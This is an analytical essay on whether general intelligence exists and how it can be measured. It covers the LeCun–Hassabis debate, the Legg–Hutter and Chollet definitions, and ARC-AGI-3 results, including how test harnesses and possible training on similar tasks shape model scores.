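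A long record of failure is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human minds. McGinn himself calls it suggestive but far from conclusive. John Locke thought that a true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn accepts that Locke now appears to have been wrong. Solving a problem proves that it was not a mystery, but failing to solve it could just mean that we need more time or a better instrument. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* also notes that culture and history can restrict the concepts available to people. A later society may therefore find a concept that every society so far has lacked.

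According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), Chomsky has suggested that agreement among researchers is a sign that a question suits the human ability to do science. But researchers can agree on a false theory, as astronomers did when they put the earth at the center of the universe, and researchers in a young science may not have reached agreement yet.

A tested theory of how people form concepts would be more useful. Chomsky proposes using experiments to identify the inborn components of human thought, and studying what early scientists found inconceivable and why. To support the claim that some ideas are beyond human minds, such a theory would have to predict which ideas people will find easy, which will take years of practice, and which they will never acquire. Researchers could check the first two predictions directly. They would have to be more careful with the third,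 because monkeys using a brain-computer interface learned over days some patterns of brain activity that they could not produce within hours.

Another kind of intelligence could provide stronger evidence. Suppose it had a theory that made accurate predictions, and generations of people tried and failed to learn the theory from it. This would suggest that the theory was beyond us, particularly if people could learn other theories of the same length from the same teacher. People might still use the predictions without understanding the theory.

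The comparison would have to account for length, because a theory can be beyond any one person just by being too long. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would read about 7 billion words. A theory that took more words than that to state, even in its shortest form, could not be read in a lifetime. Deutsch can accept this limit, since he expects technology to keep extending memory and speed. McGinn claims that a short, simple theory could also be beyond us, but so far nobody has produced good evidence of one.

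## What limits on learning mean for general intelligence

If every learner has limits, it is unclear what it means to call a machine or a person generally intelligent. Two prominent AI researchers argued about this in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people seem general to themselves because they can handle the problems they can think of, "but there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine" (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

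Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he accepted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and large AI models approximate versions of the Turing machine, the idealized computer with unlimited memory that Turing described in 1936.

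LeCun replied that much of the disagreement was about words. He agreed that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He also calculated how many ways of classifying visual inputs a brain could implement. The optic nerve has about a million fibers. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, or about 10^301,030, and 2 to the power 10^301,030 ways to assign yes or no to every input. A brain with 100 trillion connections, each described by 32 bits, can implement at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10^15 of those assignments.

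The count is correct, but the argument based on it is the same as the one about the Manchester computer, only with larger numbers. Nearly all of the total consists of patternless lists, and no physical system could store even one of them. Nothing could be general by this standard, so the count doesn't show that people are narrower than other possible learners. To show that, LeCun would have to identify useful tasks that people cannot learn and some other learner can.

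### What a universal computer can learn

A universal computer can run any program it is given, but this ability alone does not make it learn. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and a table with eight entries determines its next state from its own state and its two neighbors'. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation if someone chooses the right starting row. Whether Rule 110 learns anything depends on the program in that row.

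Hassabis's claim is literally false if learning means working out a pattern from examples. Putnam showed how to construct, for any program that predicts sequences, a computable sequence that the program never learns to predict. More time, memory or data would not help. If brains are approximately Turing machines, as Hassabis says, the argument applies to them too. The claim is closer to the truth if the data can include instructions, since a person can follow a program they didn't find themselves, but someone else must then have found it.

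A weaker version of the claim holds for learning from examples. Suppose the right answers come from a program that always finishes within a known number of steps. A learner can go through all programs from the shortest up, run each for that many steps on every example so far, and guess the first one that fits. If every input eventually comes up, the learner will settle on a correct program. But if the shortest correct program is 100 bits long, the learner may have to try about 10^30 others first. At a billion programs a second, this would take more than 30 trillion years.

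Hassabis is therefore right that a fixed system can have an enormous range in theory, and LeCun is right that we can't infer from this range what the system can learn in practice.

### Chess

LeCun's favorite example of human narrowness is chess. He says people are terrible at it because we lack the speed and memory to explore enough possible moves. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person could learn its procedure and follow it on paper, but at one position a second, they would need more than six years to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in one second.

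Search is only part of the difference. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second, because its network had learned to judge positions well. It learned this by playing about 44 million games against itself, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

People can apparently learn some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's play. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted some of these ideas and showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on puzzles based on those ideas. Four players is a very small sample, but the result is evidence against the view that people cannot understand AlphaZero's play at all. In chess, people therefore seem to be limited more by speed, memory and practice than by what they can understand, though those limits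 are still serious in timed games.

Hassabis replied that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The invention of chess is good evidence of the range of human abilities, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because people naturally invent games that suit them.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). He and his coauthors argue that evolution made people good at adapting, but only within the range of tasks that mattered for survival. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they are, limited memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

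Some researchers argue that a goal for AI research should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that the usual definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) don't meet all three criteria. In their view, matching a well-educated adult would not make a system general, because people are not general themselves. Doing well at every computable task is not feasible with finite resources.

Their alternative, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. A system wouldn't need all these skills at once. They expect specialized systems to do best, and argue that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry.

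The case for specialists relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorems, but they can't support it alone, because the tasks people care about often share structure and practice on one can improve another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Their main example, AlphaFold, shows that a system built to predict protein structures can be extremely good at it, but not that learning something else as well would have made it worse.

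In their new definition, Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful. They measure speed of learning, but a system may learn languages quickly and games slowly, so its overall speed depends on which tasks the test includes and how much each one counts.

### Two measures of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to include every task. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

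Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, as in Solomonoff induction.

Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition unfeasible because no finite system could do well in all computable environments. But the formula gives any agent a score, so it doesn't require perfection. A more serious objection is that the weights, like Solomonoff's, depend on the reference machine.

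Suppose two agents behave identically except in two environments. In the first, only pressing the left lever earns a reward of 1, and in the second, only pressing the right lever does. One agent always presses left and the other always presses right. If the first environment takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 8, the left-pressing agent gains 1/32 from this pair and the right-pressing agent gains 1/256. On a machine that swaps the two description lengths, the right-pressing agent ranks higher.

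Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that this can happen on a far larger scale. Any computable way of behaving can score as close to the maximum as desired under some reference machine. An agent that is ideal under one machine can also score close to the minimum under another.

In prediction, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total error, which matters less as data accumulate. But an agent that acts may never collect the data that would correct it. Suppose its reference machine gives most of the weight to worlds where leaving a certain room permanently ends all reward. As long as the agent gets a little reward inside the room, it will stay there and never find out that it was wrong.

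François Chollet proposed a different measure in 2019. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how difficult it was to generalize. Leaving out the weights for how much each task matters, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalizing) / (priors + experience).

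Suppose two systems become equally good at the same game. One started with 6 units of relevant knowledge and gained 2 from practice, while the other started with 1 and gained 3. The second counts as twice as intelligent because it reached the same skill with half the total knowledge, 4 units instead of 8. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, the two would score the same if they earned equal rewards, and a system with all the answers built in could score higher than both.

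Chollet's formula for intelligence measures priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real system, and its results depend on the choice of reference machine. He limits the formula to a chosen range of tasks and grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues say their own definition is closest to his, but they object to calling it general and to using people as the benchmark.

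### General relative to what

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that nobody can say whether a system is general without specifying a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a budget. One of his nine conditions for AGI is breadth, which requires the system to succeed on at least a given share of tasks drawn at random.

His proof that the answer depends on the distribution of tasks is simple. He takes one task that a system does well and one that it does badly, and makes each the only task in its own distribution. The system passes on the first distribution and fails on the second. The proof is valid, but nobody would propose either distribution as a test of generality.

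Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system fail, but his theorem allows changes larger than the failure rate the test tolerates. Suppose the test tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%. To make the system fail the test, added tasks that it cannot do would have to make up just over 4% of the new mixture. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system already fails at the highest rate the test tolerates.

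Still, his demand for a stated set of tasks is reasonable, and it helps with the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis. People can be extremely general over the tasks that human societies have found worth doing, yet extremely specialized over all computable tasks. Once someone has chosen a distribution of tasks, we can test a system on a random sample from it. If the system succeeds on all 300 tasks in a sample, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of tasks in that distribution.

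### A test with limited priors

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to put his definition into practice. Since he couldn't measure a system's priors, he limited the priors that the tasks would require. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the concepts that the tasks rely on, such as objects and basic topology, which children typically acquire before age four. The public training tasks are meant to expose solvers to all of these concepts.

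Companies can still prepare models for the ARC tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how a company could have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's color code in its reasoning about grid numbers, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

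The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the pairs of grids with small games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colors and can use a few keys, an undo button and sometimes click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use only objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

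Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves a player needs, since moves measure how much experience the player used. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for a level is calculated by dividing the human number of moves by the AI's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human standard is 10 scores 1%. The time or computation it spends thinking between moves doesn't count.

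People solved every game. The best AI score at release was 0.37%, which the foundation revised to 0.50% in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions, and 99.9% with more of OpenAI's own software around it. An EconoTimes article still gave the same two results on October 28, 2026.

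### What the harness contributes

A *harness* is the software that runs a model through a test. It shows the model each screen, sends the model's moves back to the test and controls what the model can consult later. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's maker designed. For Astra, it also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort.

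| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

High reasoning effort helped a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest setting.

Astra's weights presumably stay fixed during a game, so it can keep what it learns only in its notes or in the record of earlier moves. The harness determines what stays in that record, which makes the harness part of the learning rule. Astra's two scores therefore belong to two different learners with the same weights. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored using the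 Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is between that 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored with the same harness.

The Provider Adapter is built on the assumption that earlier reasoning will be useful later, which suits almost any task that unfolds over time. Other harnesses contain much more specific knowledge. With one handwritten harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the relevant prior knowledge was in the harness and was specific to the game they knew.

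Schema, a harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), falls between these cases. It makes a model write a program that predicts how the game works, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Zeng and colleagues report a score of about 99% on the public games without any change to the models' weights. ARC Prize has not verified this score, and the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested an even simpler built-in method on a preview of the games. Their program learned nothing and explored each game systematically, keeping track of the screens it had reached. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels and came third, well ahead of agents based on language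 models.

Chollet would exclude harnesses that people made for ARC-AGI-3 or that contain knowledge of its format. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepts general features available to all of a company's customers, if the settings and cost are clear. This distinction is sensible because it separates knowledge of particular games from a general ability to remember.

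Much of the difference between Astra's result and GPT-5.6 Sol's must come from the models' weights, because memory alone does not explain it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two memory features that Astra used: preserved reasoning and condensed histories. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first, but its score on the public games rose only from 13.3% to 38.3%.

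### Priors in the weights

ARC limits the priors a solver needs, but it can't prevent a solver from having others. Astra came to the games with whatever it had learned in training. For example, it described them in its own compact algebraic notation, recording where objects were and which moves to make in what order. ARC Prize reports that with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI systems, even after those systems could finish the games.

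Astra learned these games from less experience than people needed, measured by the number of moves. Chollet's formula also divides by priors, which nobody has measured for Astra or for people. Human players start with the abilities they evolved and a childhood of handling objects, and many have played video games. Astra was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. It may also have practiced on similar games, since it came out six months after the format became public.

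Some evidence suggests that such practice affected an earlier model. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of a familiar type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

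ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can. Much of what people learn lacks the fixed rules and definite goals that the games have.

The test also cannot reveal the blind spots LeCun has in mind, because its designers kept only games that people could solve, usually within about 20 minutes. A game whose goal depended on the parity of a hidden subset of 30 switches would almost certainly be left out. Untrained players would see no pattern, although a short program could find the subset from about 40 examples. People can find it too, but only by working through Gaussian elimination on paper, a method that other people had to invent first.
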